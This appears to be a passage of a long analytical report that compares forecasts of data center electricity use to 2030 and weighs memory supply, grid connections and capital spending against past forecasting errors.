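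In *GS SUSTAIN* (March 4, 2026), Goldman Sachs forecasts that data center power demand will be 220% higher in 2030 than in 2023. GlobalData, a market research company, expects consumption to triple from 2024 to 2030, according to Infomediu's *Global data center power consumption to rise threefold by 2030, forecasts GlobalData*.

| | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Growth per year | Use in 2030 from the IEA's starting point (TWh) |
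|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, high-growth view | ~1,110 | over 2,200 | ~15% | ~960 |
| S&P Global, low-end case | 860 | 1,587 | 13% | ~895 |
| GlobalData | – | ~1,310 | 21% (from 2024) | ~1,310 |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 | over 1,200 | at least 22% | at least ~1,300 |
| Goldman Sachs | – | ~1,150 | 18% (from 2023) | ~1,150 |
| BloombergNEF | 500 | 1,114 | 17% | ~1,080 |
| IEA, November 2026 | 485 | about 1,000 | ~16% | about 1,000 |
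| IEA Base Case, April 2026 | 485 | 945 | 14% | 945 |
| JLL | ~450 to 500 | ~870 to 970 | ~14% | ~940 |

(Numbers marked "~" are conversions or estimates. The totals for Goldman Sachs and GlobalData use the IEA's figures of 360 TWh for 2023 and 416 TWh for 2024.)

### Why S&P's figures are so high

S&P's figure of 860 TWh for 2025 is 77% above the IEA's estimate and nearly twice Gartner's. If data centers' consumption grew from 2023 to 2025 at the pace the IEA estimates, S&P's figure implies that they used about 640 TWh in 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă's best range for that year was 300 to 380 TWh.

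Part of the difference is cryptocurrency mining, which Grama lists alongside hyperscale, enterprise and leased data centers, and which the IEA probably leaves out. Mining can't easily explain all of it, though. S&P has European data centers using 145 TWh in 2025, twice the IEA's 72 TWh, so miners in Europe would have to use as much electricity as all the other data centers there combined. The remainder outside North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region is also large, at about 100 TWh in 2030. The IEA has less than 9 TWh that year for Africa, the Middle East, and Central and South America together. (The regions may not match exactly. Russia, for instance, could be in S&P's remainder.)

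A higher load factor may account for some of the rest. S&P Global (2025) forecast that utilities would supply 61.8 GW to US data centers by the end of 2025, including power for cooling and lighting. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 366 TWh of electricity for the same year, which would mean a load factor of 68%. At the IEA's load factor of 48%, 61.8 GW would amount to about 260 TWh, much closer to the IEA's US figure of 224 TWh. The 68% is an upper estimate because the 61.8 GW excludes enterprise sites, while the 366 TWh may include them.

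An analyst at 451 Research, the S&P unit behind these numbers, told Grama that data centers have consistently requested more power than they need. If the unit's gigawatt figures partly reflect those requests, assuming a high load factor would compound the overestimate.

S&P's growth rates are similar to the IEA's. Its low-end case grows by 13% a year, slightly slower than the IEA's Base Case. For its high-growth view, the S&P Global trends report gives growth of 17% to 2026 and 14% a year after that, so reaching 2,200 TWh by 2030 requires a starting point of about 1,110 TWh in 2025. S&P's two figures for 2030 therefore differ mostly because they have different starting points. Rallies' *S&P Global Projects 12%-16% Annual Data Center Growth* reports that S&P has since published a range of 12% to 16% a year from 2025 to 2030. The IEA's growth rate is in the middle of that range.

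Readers who see only the largest number miss this context. ESG News' *S&P Global Outlines 2026 Clean Energy Pressures Driven by AI Growth* opens by saying that demand could exceed 2,200 TWh, but doesn't label that figure "high-growth" there. The name "low-end case" is misleading in the other direction, since S&P's US report uses nearly the same North American numbers for its base forecast.

### When does BloombergNEF expect 1,114 TWh?

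Some coverage probably gives the wrong year for BloombergNEF's figure. ESD News' *Solar set to achieve generation dominance by 2032* reports that data center demand more than doubles to 1,114 TWh by 2050. The same sentence gives that amount as both 3.6% of total demand and a tenth of the world's electricity, which can't both be true.

The shares of world demand suggest that the 1,114 TWh figure is for 2030. BloombergNEF's 500 TWh was 1.9% of world demand in 2025, so the world total was about 26,300 TWh. If 1,114 TWh is 3.6%, the total has risen 18%, to about 30,900 TWh. Over five years, that is 3.3% a year, in line with the IEA's expectations for world electricity demand. Over 25 years, it would be well under 1% a year, which doesn't fit a scenario where electric vehicles and data centers drive rapid growth.

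Other coverage of the outlook fits this reading. Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF ups BESS forecast as renewables add resilience* reports a forecast that data center use will triple to about 1,500 TWh by 2035, so 1,114 TWh must come earlier. Latitude Media's *Will data center demand extend the life of fossil fuel plants* covers an apparently older edition, which put data centers at 4.5% of demand in 2035 and 8.7% in 2050. The "tenth" therefore presumably refers to 2050 and the 3.6% to about 2030. The arithmetic would also allow 2031 or 2032 for the 3.6%, which would put BloombergNEF's 2030 figure closer to the IEA's.

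### What a load factor does to 200 GW

JLL's projection shows how much depends on the conversion from gigawatts:

200 GW × 8.76 × 0.5 = 876 TWh

200 GW × 8.76 × 0.8 = 1,402 TWh

JLL's forecast is below the IEA's Base Case at a load factor of 50% and well above Gartner's 1,200 TWh at 80%. The gap between those two results is 526 TWh, more than the IEA estimates all data centers used in 2025.

Published utilization rates can differ and still be reasonable because analysts divide electricity use by different kinds of capacity. BloombergNEF's 2025 figures of 500 TWh and 84 GW imply 68% utilization, and Goldman Sachs assumes 70% for US data centers, according to the American Public Power Association. The IEA's rate is 48%, based on the capacity of whole facilities. Dividing the IEA's 485 TWh by its 82 GW of IT capacity also gives 68%. BloombergNEF's 84 GW is therefore probably IT capacity, so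 its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that it assumes busier data centers than the IEA does.

It is harder to tell which kind of capacity JLL uses. Its regional figures imply about 103 GW in 2025, between the IEA's 82 GW for IT equipment and 114 GW for whole facilities. One way around the problem is to choose the load factor that gives a sensible answer for 2025. For 103 GW to have used 450 to 500 TWh, the load factor must have been 50% to 55%, and the same percentages give 870 to 970 TWh in 2030. (S&P's 860 TWh would require those 103 GW to run at 95%, another sign that S&P counts much more or assumes much heavier use.)

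JLL expects capacity to grow by 17% a year in the Americas, 12% in the Asia-Pacific region and 10% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It also expects enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use, to shrink by 6% in the Asia-Pacific region as work moves to the cloud. The IEA's Base Case has enterprise data centers growing strongly worldwide, so forecasts with similar totals can differ on whether companies will do more or less of their computing in their own data centers.

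### Growth rates without a starting point

Goldman Sachs forecasts 220% growth, which means that data centers would use 3.2 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2023. The 2030 total depends on the estimate for 2023. It would be about 1,150 TWh based on the IEA's estimate of 360 TWh, and between 960 and 1,220 TWh based on Kamiya and Coroamă's range.

Webull, an investment platform, relays a commentator's summary with a higher number, in which Goldman expects consumption to rise by 905 TWh to 1,350 TWh. Those figures imply growth of 203% from a starting point of 445 TWh, which doesn't match the 220% that Goldman itself publishes. Reaching 1,350 TWh after 220% growth would require consumption of about 420 TWh in 2023, above the top of Kamiya and Coroamă's range. Goldman's published percentage is therefore the safer figure to use.

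In December, Goldman Sachs (2025) raised its base case for growth from 2023 to 2030 to 175%, from 165%. The IEA's April projection amounts to 162% growth over the same period, almost the same as Goldman's earlier forecast, and its November figure of roughly 1,000 TWh amounts to 178%. The IEA therefore reached Goldman's December position about a year later, after Goldman had revised its forecast again.

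GlobalData expects data center electricity use to grow 21.1% a year from 2024, the closest match to Gartner's forecast, which works out to 20.8% over the same years by Morgan's calculation. At GlobalData's rate, use would reach about 1,220 TWh in 2030 starting from Gartner's 2024 figure, or 1,310 TWh starting from the IEA's. Agreement between two market research firms is limited support for growth this fast, since neither firm's method is clear.

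### Is Gartner above Schneider Electric's highest scenario?

The scenarios from Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, cover only AI, so they aren't comparable with Gartner's total of 1,200 TWh for all data centers. Press reports in June 2026 wrongly compared the two, saying that Gartner's figure exceeded even Schneider's highest scenario.

The scenarios come from Paccou and Wijnhoven (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and electricity*, a report by Schneider's research institute. Techzine's *Schneider Electric warns of AI’s impact on energy use* and Smartgridsinfo (2025) give the figures:

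| AI electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Without Boundaries | 100 | 880 | 1,370 |
| Sustainable AI | 100 | 620 | 785 |
| Limits to Growth | 100 | 510 | 570 |
| Energy Crisis | 100 | falling after a peak of 670 in 2029 | 190 |

Schneider's figures are best compared with the AI part of Gartner's forecast. AI-optimized servers would use an estimated 565 TWh in 2030, or about 870 TWh with a proportional share of cooling and other infrastructure. If Schneider's figures include cooling, Gartner's forecast is about level with Schneider's highest scenario but does not exceed it. If they cover only servers, Gartner's forecast falls between the Limits to Growth and Sustainable AI scenarios. The servers-only reading seems more likely, because Schneider's 100 TWh for 2025 is close to Gartner's 95 TWh for servers and well below its 147 TWh with infrastructure.

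Schneider's figures differ sharply from the IEA's. Even in its Limits to Growth scenario, where shortages of grid power and chips slow AI's expansion, AI's electricity use rises fivefold in five years. The IEA expects use at AI-focused data centers to triple, to about 465 TWh.

Paccou and Wijnhoven used system dynamics, a kind of model in which quantities feed back on each other over time. More AI use leads to more data centers, for example, which strain the grid and slow further construction. In the Energy Crisis scenario growth outruns the power supply and then reverses, which a model that only extends a growth rate could not produce. The method is good for exploring how things might go wrong, but it gives little guidance on which outcome is likely. Schneider Electric (2024) describes the scenarios as tools for understanding and says they "are not predictions". They also predate the spending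 increases of 2025 and 2026. (The company's later scenarios, in Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI’s energy problem* (2025), run from 127 to 504 TWh in 2030 but cover only the United States, so they are not a downward revision.)

A similar mismatch affects the academic projection in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026). The paper adds up the expected electricity use of leading AI operators under three scenarios for how fast they build new sites, and describes the result as consistent in magnitude with the IEA's 945 TWh. But the IEA's figure also includes every small colocation site and company server room. If the leading AI operators alone used about 945 TWh, the world total would be well above that, so the paper doesn't confirm the IEA's projection.

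### Does the method explain the result?

In these forecasts, the growth rate seems to depend only weakly on the method. BloombergNEF models demand from a database of individual data centers and construction projects and expects growth of 17% a year. S&P and JLL also track data centers and the capacity coming onto the market, but they expect 13% to 15%. The IEA starts from server shipments and expects 14% to 16%. Goldman, whose latest revision is tied to higher spending by hyperscale companies, expects 18%. Gartner, whose method isn't public, forecasts the highest growth.

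In July 2026, BloombergNEF applied two methods to the same place, the United States, which is a better test of how the choice of method affects a forecast. Its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts US capacity at 118 GW in 2030, based on the project pipeline. A second scenario, based on expected sales of AI chips, differs by 42 GW, according to Utility Dive, which would put it at about 160 GW, over a third higher. BloombergNEF treats the chip-based figure as an upper bound because it assumes that only chip supply limits construction. The gap between the two scenarios therefore reflects the removal of other constraints as well as the change in method.

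Forecasts based on spending can overstate electricity use, because spending can grow much faster than electricity use when chips get more expensive, as they do in IDC's latest forecasts.

A forecast's date seems to matter more than its method. Gartner raised its 2030 total by at least 22% between November 2025 and June 2026. Goldman raised its growth forecast from 175% to 220% in about three months, which increased its implied total by 16%. BloombergNEF's US figure for 2030 rose 52% from December to July, and S&P Global (2026) reports 183.2 GW of US demand in 2030, up from 134.4 GW in the previous autumn's forecast. The IEA's forecast changed least, by about 6% from April to November.

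Some of the world totals in the ranking are therefore probably out of date. BloombergNEF raised its US forecast by about 40 GW, which would use over 200 TWh a year at the ratio of electricity to capacity in its 2025 figures. If its May world total of 1,114 TWh was based on the older US forecast, the updated total would be above 1,300 TWh, higher than Gartner's published minimum. S&P's low-end case would rise by a similar amount, to about 1,850 TWh.

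These revisions are not independent evidence of faster growth, because the same few companies account for much of the announced projects and spending behind them. The announced US data center pipeline grew by 101 GW between BloombergNEF's two forecasts, and LongPort, an investment platform, links Goldman's revision to larger budgets at the major cloud companies. If those companies cut their plans, most of these forecasts would fall together.

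The forecasters' commercial interests don't closely match how high their projections are. JLL earns money when clients lease and build data centers, yet its projection is the lowest. Goldman Sachs, which advises investors and raises money for companies, is in the middle. BloombergNEF and S&P sell data and analysis to people making energy and investment decisions, so they benefit from attention to the subject whether projections are high or low. Schneider's interest is easier to see in its advice than in its totals. Its highest scenario is a warning about waste, and its report recommends efficient cooling, energy storage and grid upgrades, all areas in which the company does business.

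## How much growth will chips and power supply allow?

Operators may want far more data center capacity by 2030 than they can build and power. A forecast of what they want would then be higher than a forecast of what they will have, even if both forecasters expected the same interest in AI. This could explain much of why Gartner expects 64 GW more capacity in 2030 than the IEA does. The IEA's central projection allows for shortages of equipment and grid connections, but Gartner hasn't said whether its forecast does.

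### Memory for AI chips

The tightest worldwide limit is probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that keeps AI chips supplied with data. The IEA cites analysts' estimates that current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

AI chips need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with each generation. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes in 2023 and should have over 1,000 by 2027. A gigabyte of HBM also takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least late 2027.

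The 25 GW figure could change even without new factories. Memory makers can raise it by shifting production from phones and computers to AI. But if new chips need more memory per watt, the same memory supply will support fewer gigawatts of servers.

Packaging, the final stage of chip production, also limited AI chip output in 2025. This stage encloses the silicon in a casing that distributes power and manages heat. The IEA gives no gigawatt figure for this limit. The 2026 conflict in the Middle East then disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and can't replace. Qatar had produced about a third of the world's helium. By April, chip makers were relying on inventories and other suppliers to keep production going.

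### Does Gartner's forecast fit the memory limit?

The 25 GW covers only servers, so comparing it with Gartner's figures requires a PUE. In the IEA's Base Case, operators add 92 GW of IT equipment and 112 GW of total capacity by 2030, a ratio of about 1.2. Using 1.2 as the PUE:

25 GW × 1.2 = 30 GW

Gartner expects operators to add 28 GW in 2026, just under this limit, and then about 40 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, a third above it. The IEA projects an average of 22 GW a year, well below the limit.

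This estimate depends heavily on the ratio of total to server electricity. At Gartner's ratio of about 1.55, the same memory would support 39 GW a year, almost enough for Gartner's later additions.

Both calculations are too generous, because they compare the limit with net growth. Chip makers also have to supply chips for the servers that replace old ones. Gartner's figures imply that operators added about 10 GW of AI servers in 2025. If those servers last five years, operators will have to replace them in 2030, and Gartner's forecast would require 36 to 43 GW of new AI servers that year. To support that many, memory supply would have to grow by 13% to 20% a year from 2027 to 2030.

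Growth that fast seems achievable. In the IEA's Base Case, AI chip shipments grow about 17% a year from 2025 to 2030, although that figure counts chips, not gigawatts.

If memory supply stayed at 25 GW a year instead, chip makers could supply 125 GW of AI servers from 2026 to 2030. About 22 GW of those would replace machines in use in 2025, leaving 103 GW of growth, or 124 GW with cooling. Adding the IEA's 114 GW for 2025 gives a total of 238 GW, which would use about 1,000 TWh at a load factor of 48%.

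The estimate happens to match the IEA's November projection. It assumes that operators install every AI server that the memory supply allows, and that conventional servers need no extra capacity. It suggests that Gartner's forecast depends on memory supply rising after 2027, while the IEA's depends on it much less.

### Waiting for power

Power equipment and grid connections take longer to get than data centers take to build. The waiting times below are the IEA's, and the last column counts them from the end of 2026.

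| | Time needed | Ready if ordered at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 1 to 2 years | 2027 to 2028 |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years | 2031 |
| Grid connection, in many places | up to 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |

Many sites that open by 2030 will therefore need turbines already on order or grid connections already requested. Long waits don't cap the world's yearly additions the way memory supply does, because many projects can wait at once. If every connection took seven years, sites that applied in 2023 could still open in 2030. But the surge in applications is recent, so much of the resulting capacity may arrive after 2030. The IEA expects the physical limits to ease around then and sees more room for higher-than-expected growth.

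The world as a whole should have enough electricity for data centers. Gartner expects their electricity use to rise by an average of 166 TWh a year from 2027 to 2030, about 15% of the yearly growth the IEA expects in total world consumption. The difficulty is delivering the electricity where developers want to build.

Operators can also make better use of their existing connections. The IEA cites EPRI research in which hyperscale sites used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average, and smaller colocation sites used 57%. Some of the unused capacity is reserved for peaks and equipment failures, but operators could probably fit more servers into many sites without a new connection.

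Local opposition is harder to measure. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to figures cited by the IEA. An advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including IT equipment, so those projects might amount to 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if the $98 billion leaves out the servers. At that rate, opposition would affect 8 to 10 GW a year, which is substantial compared with the additions either organization expects. But some of those projects will still go ahead, and developers can move others.

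### Why connection queues overstate demand

By January 2026, customers waiting to connect to the Texas grid had requested over 230 GW, almost three times the state's record demand. The grid couldn't serve them all without a huge expansion.

There wouldn't be enough chips for all these projects either. If data centers still make up about three-quarters of the queue, as they did in 2024, they account for roughly 170 GW. At 30 GW a year, equipping them would take the world's entire supply of AI memory for almost six years.

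Developers have good reasons to request more power than they will use. A company can apply at several sites and build at only one. It can also request enough power for the largest site it might want, since applying again later would mean another long wait. As the queue grows, developers have more reason to apply early, which lengthens it further.

Power plants are also waiting to connect to the grid in Texas, including 225 GW of wind and solar and 57 GW of gas. These figures are a poor forecast of supply, just as the data centers' requests are a poor forecast of demand.

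### Gas plants at the data center

Some developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. The IEA projects that data centers will have 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would support only about 9 to 20 GW of data center demand, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A 1 GW site that relies on its own gas plant needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to be as reliable as a grid connection.

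Developers have proposed over 75 GW of these plants. The IEA checked 50 GW of them using satellite images and found that work hadn't begun on three-quarters of that capacity by February 2026. About 13 GW was complete, under construction or in site preparation, slightly below the low end of the IEA's projection.

Cost probably won't stop many of the others. Onsite power from less reliable turbines costs roughly $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. At the 70% load factor the IEA uses for this comparison, paying $140 more per megawatt-hour would add about $860 a year for each kilowatt of demand. That is about 2% of the cost of building and equipping a kilowatt of AI data center capacity, and far less than the owner would lose by leaving the servers idle for a year.

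Turbine supply is a bigger obstacle. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW of turbines a year for all customers, and global orders rose by 70% in 2025. US buyers alone ordered about 54 GW that year, around a tenth of it directly for data centers. The IEA doubts that large-scale onsite generation will be faster than waiting for a grid connection.

Even 20 GW of demand supported by onsite power is less than a third of the capacity gap between Gartner and the IEA. The 20 GW projection comes from the IEA, so its central case probably already includes much of that power. To justify its higher figure on these grounds, Gartner would need to expect considerably more onsite power than the IEA does, or faster grid connections.

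### How much capacity will the spending buy?

Capital spending gives more support to Gartner's forecast for 2026. In April the IEA expected spending by the largest technology companies to rise 75% in 2026, to about $715 billion. Data centers added about 17 GW of capacity in 2025, according to the IEA's figures. If additions grew as fast as spending, they would reach 30 GW in 2026, close to Gartner's 28 GW.

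The cost per gigawatt would have to rise by about a third for additions to reach only 22 GW, the IEA's yearly average. That could easily happen with memory so expensive. Some of the money also pays for buildings that will open later, so spending can rise well before capacity does.

The later years look harder to finance. The IEA expects $3.9 trillion of data center investment from 2026 to 2030, or about $35 billion for each gigawatt of growth in its Base Case. At that cost per gigawatt, the 186 GW that Gartner expects would require $6.5 trillion, or $1.3 trillion a year.

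Technology companies can't pay for that out of their current earnings. The IEA expected capital spending to use almost all of the largest companies' operating cash in 2026. AI companies had already issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025, and investors were growing wary. By February 2026, the neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI computing, had lost almost all the stock market value they had gained since March 2025.

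### More efficient AI, but more of it

While chips and power are scarce, efficiency gains may do little to reduce electricity use. An operator that needs less energy per task can use the same servers for more tasks or heavier ones. The IEA estimates that leading AI chips do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year, and cites research finding that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. But major AI providers reported three times as many active users as a year earlier.

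Some newer tasks need far more energy. Counting only the GPUs, the IEA estimates that a medium-sized model uses about 0.05 watt-hours for a simple text response, while an AI agent that reasons through a job in several steps uses about 50 watt-hours. Agents can also keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer, so people's time doesn't limit their use in the way it limits chatbots.

In slides from June 2026, the IEA says that its electricity projection implies a surge in newer uses such as agents. Simple text generation takes so little energy that today's data centers could produce more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. If agents prove less useful than expected, operators could have more servers than they need, and both forecasts could be too high.

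### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Spending has kept up with the plans. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, so they alone should exceed the $715 billion that the IEA expected in April from a slightly larger group. Amazon and Google have said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

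A trillion dollars from four companies would be well above the IEA's average of $780 billion a year for all data center investment. The comparison isn't exact, because Amazon's budget also covers robots and satellites. Some of the money will also go toward higher prices. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources think high-bandwidth memory could more than double in price that year.

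The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year before. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's was negative by $42.4 billion. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that some of Microsoft's rivals are relying more on capital markets to cover their infrastructure costs. Borrowing can keep spending rising for a while, but the spending then depends on lenders' confidence as well as the companies' own.

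None of these figures measures how much capacity operators have switched on. Amazon's chief executive said in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.3 million a year. If each chip draws 1 to 2 kW, including its share of the server's power, Amazon is adding roughly 2 to 4.5 GW of AI servers a year. The power draw per chip is only a guess, and one company's pace isn't enough to work out the world total.

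The evidence of delays is clearer. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that up to half of the capacity planned for the year could be late. Such delays would undermine the forecasts less than they seem to, because a sensible forecaster already assumes that many announced projects will miss their dates.

Microsoft then cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with some GPU capacity. The suppliers now expect to deliver it in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes construction delays at the neoclouds involved, which Business Insider examined using satellite images. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital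 Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that one neocloud, IREN, has moved a revenue target into 2027. Microsoft's cut is less than 1% of the four companies' planned spending, and a delay of a few months would hardly affect the total for 2030.

Memory suppliers expect the shortage to last longer than the IEA's minimum. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory chip maker, expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October it warned that the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, doubts that supply will catch up with demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). These companies benefit when customers fear a shortage and sign long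 contracts, so their warnings deserve some skepticism.

Production could also grow quickly from 25 GW a year and still fall short through 2030 if demand grows faster. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, about a third more than in 2025, and some of that spending should increase memory output by 2028.

*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' concern that the memory market could swing from shortage back to oversupply, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also discusses the risk of overcapacity. A glut caused by new factories would make Gartner's forecast easier to reach, but one caused by a collapse in AI spending would make it much harder.

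Growth in 2026 and 2027 will probably be faster than the IEA projected in April. Spending is higher than the IEA expected, and the known delays at Microsoft's suppliers are short. Gartner's 28 GW for 2026 looks possible, though late deliveries could push some of it into 2027. There is much less evidence about 2028 to 2030, when meeting Gartner's forecast would require both more memory and much more money.

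## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

For years, the best-known forecasts of how much electricity computers would use were far too high. Recent ones have missed in both directions, and some came close on the world total but were badly wrong about AI or individual countries. Only a handful of forecasts can be fairly compared with actual use. The figures for actual use are also estimates, uncertain by about 10%, so a smaller gap may not mean the forecast was wrong.

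### Half of all US electricity

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes magazine that the internet was driving up demand for coal. Their article, reproduced in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. In a longer report, Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of US electricity in 1998 and the whole "digital economy" used 13%. He expected the digital economy's share to reach half within a decade.

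Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Berkeley Lab, redid the calculation with colleagues, using measured data. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) cut the estimate of the internet's share by about a factor of eight. Mills had assumed, for example, that a PC and monitor drew 1,000 watts, when the measured figure was 150 to 200. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, even counting the electricity used to manufacture it.

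Mills's 8% came to 290 TWh. The IEA estimates that all US data centers used 224 TWh in 2025, after three years of an AI boom. (Mills also counted PCs, telecommunications equipment and the factories that made the hardware, so his category was much wider.)

Growth in US electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterward, according to testimony from the head of the EIA that Koomey quotes. It should have sped up if the internet had been adding demand on that scale. Mills had pointed to over 300 TWh of commercial electricity that the EIA listed under "other", but almost two-thirds of that was an accounting correction unrelated to computers.

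The same check is still useful for data centers, but less so because they cluster geographically. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) shows that only one of four major Ohio utility areas has had significant demand growth in recent years, and says that many states have had none. This is good evidence against a nationwide surge, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth in a few places, which most forecasters expect.

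Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use* describes another inflated forecast, from 2017, in which data centers could account for over a fifth of the world's energy use by 2030. The figure presumably refers to electricity, because a fifth of all energy would be roughly all the electricity the world uses. Electricity supplied only about 20% of final energy in 2023, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand rose moderately in 2023*. A fifth of electricity would be about 6,700 TWh in 2030, more than five times Gartner's forecast of 1,200 TWh.

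### Was electricity use flat from 2010 to 2018?

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, rejected this kind of extrapolation. They counted the equipment in data centers and estimated that its electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018.

Over the same period, data center traffic rose 11-fold. An analyst who assumed that electricity use grows in line with traffic would have expected over 2,000 TWh in 2018, ten times too much. The number of compute instances (virtual machines, several of which can share one physical server) reached 6.5 times its 2010 level:

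1.06 ÷ 6.5 = 0.16

Electricity use per compute instance fell by 84%, or about 20% a year. Koomey (2020) lists the main causes in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. Operators needed a fifth as many servers for each workload, the energy intensity of servers fell by three quarters, and the average PUE fell by 25%. Storage drives needed just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte.

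Later estimates support the level of 205 TWh better than they support the flat trend. REGlobal's *Energy for AI* reproduces an IEA passage in which consumption grows by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 10% a year from 2015 to 2024. Working back from the IEA's 415 TWh for 2024, and using its growth rate of 12% a year for the five years to 2024, gives about 175 TWh in 2015 and 220 TWh in 2018. If that is right, data centers' electricity use rose by about a quarter between 2015 and 2018, the last three years of the supposed plateau.

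Researchers disagreed even more about 2020. Mytton cites 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute. These were the two research groups whose global models Mytton's review had found credible. The IEA's later figures imply about 265 TWh, so Masanet's figure was about 25% too low and Hintemann's about 50% too high, unless they counted different things.

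Masanet and colleagues also calculated that further efficiency gains could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand for computing. They were describing what was possible if governments and companies kept pushing for efficiency, and they warned against complacency, as the Bren School's *Researchers have developed the most detailed model to date* reports. Later growth doesn't refute their calculation, but anyone who took it as a forecast would have been badly wrong, since the IEA estimates that data centers used 360 TWh in 2023, 75% above the 2018 figure.

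### Why efficiency stopped offsetting growth

Some of the savings of the 2010s were hard to repeat. Another 25% cut in PUE would take the world average from 1.38 to about 1.04, lower than the best hyperscale sites achieve. Operators had also saved electricity by moving work from half-idle machines in company server rooms to busier ones in large data centers, but they can move each workload this way only once. According to the IEA passage, several efficiency gains, including this shift, were faster before 2015 than after.

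The hardware changed too. The world's stock of servers grew by only 30% from 2010 to 2018, but the US stock almost doubled from 2018 to 2024. Many of the new machines were AI servers, whose power density rose 11-fold from 2020 to 2025, according to the IEA.

Efficiency is still improving, but operators have used the gains to run more and heavier tasks. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task falls tenfold each year, far faster than the 20% annual fall for compute instances in the 2010s. *Our new article published today in Joule* (Koomey, 2021) explains that growth in data traffic need not raise energy use, because the result depends on how fast efficiency improves. By the same reasoning, energy use can still rise despite rapid efficiency gains if demand grows faster.

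### The IEA's 2024 projection for 2026

In January 2024, the IEA projected that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh (Open Legal Blog Archive, *The IEA Electricity 2024*, 2024). Cryptocurrency accounted for 160 TWh of the base case, which leaves about 640 TWh for data centers.

Gartner now forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, and interpolating the IEA's April Base Case gives about 555 to 577 TWh. If 2026 turns out as expected, the IEA's 2024 projection was 11% to 15% too high. Most of the error came from its estimate for 2022, which was 350 TWh excluding cryptocurrency, while the IEA's later figures imply about 320 TWh. Its projected growth rate of about 16% a year was close to the 15% needed to get from 320 to 565 TWh.

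The details were much less accurate than the total:

| | Projected for 2026 in January 2024 (TWh) | Current figure for 2026 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| World, without cryptocurrency | ~640 | ~555 to 577 |
| United States | almost 260 | ~255 |
| China | around 300 | ~140 |
| European Union | almost 150 | ~80 (all of Europe) |
| AI servers | at least ~73 | 175 |

(The current regional figures assume constant growth in the IEA's Base Case from 2025 to 2030. The 175 TWh is Gartner's.)

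The IEA's projections for China and the European Union were about twice as high as the current figures. Together with the projection for the United States, they added up to 710 TWh, more than the base case projected for the whole world excluding cryptocurrency, so the regional numbers must have come from sources with different definitions. The chapter lists 5G mobile networks as a cause of growth in both the United States and China, so some of those sources may have counted telecommunications equipment that the IEA now excludes.

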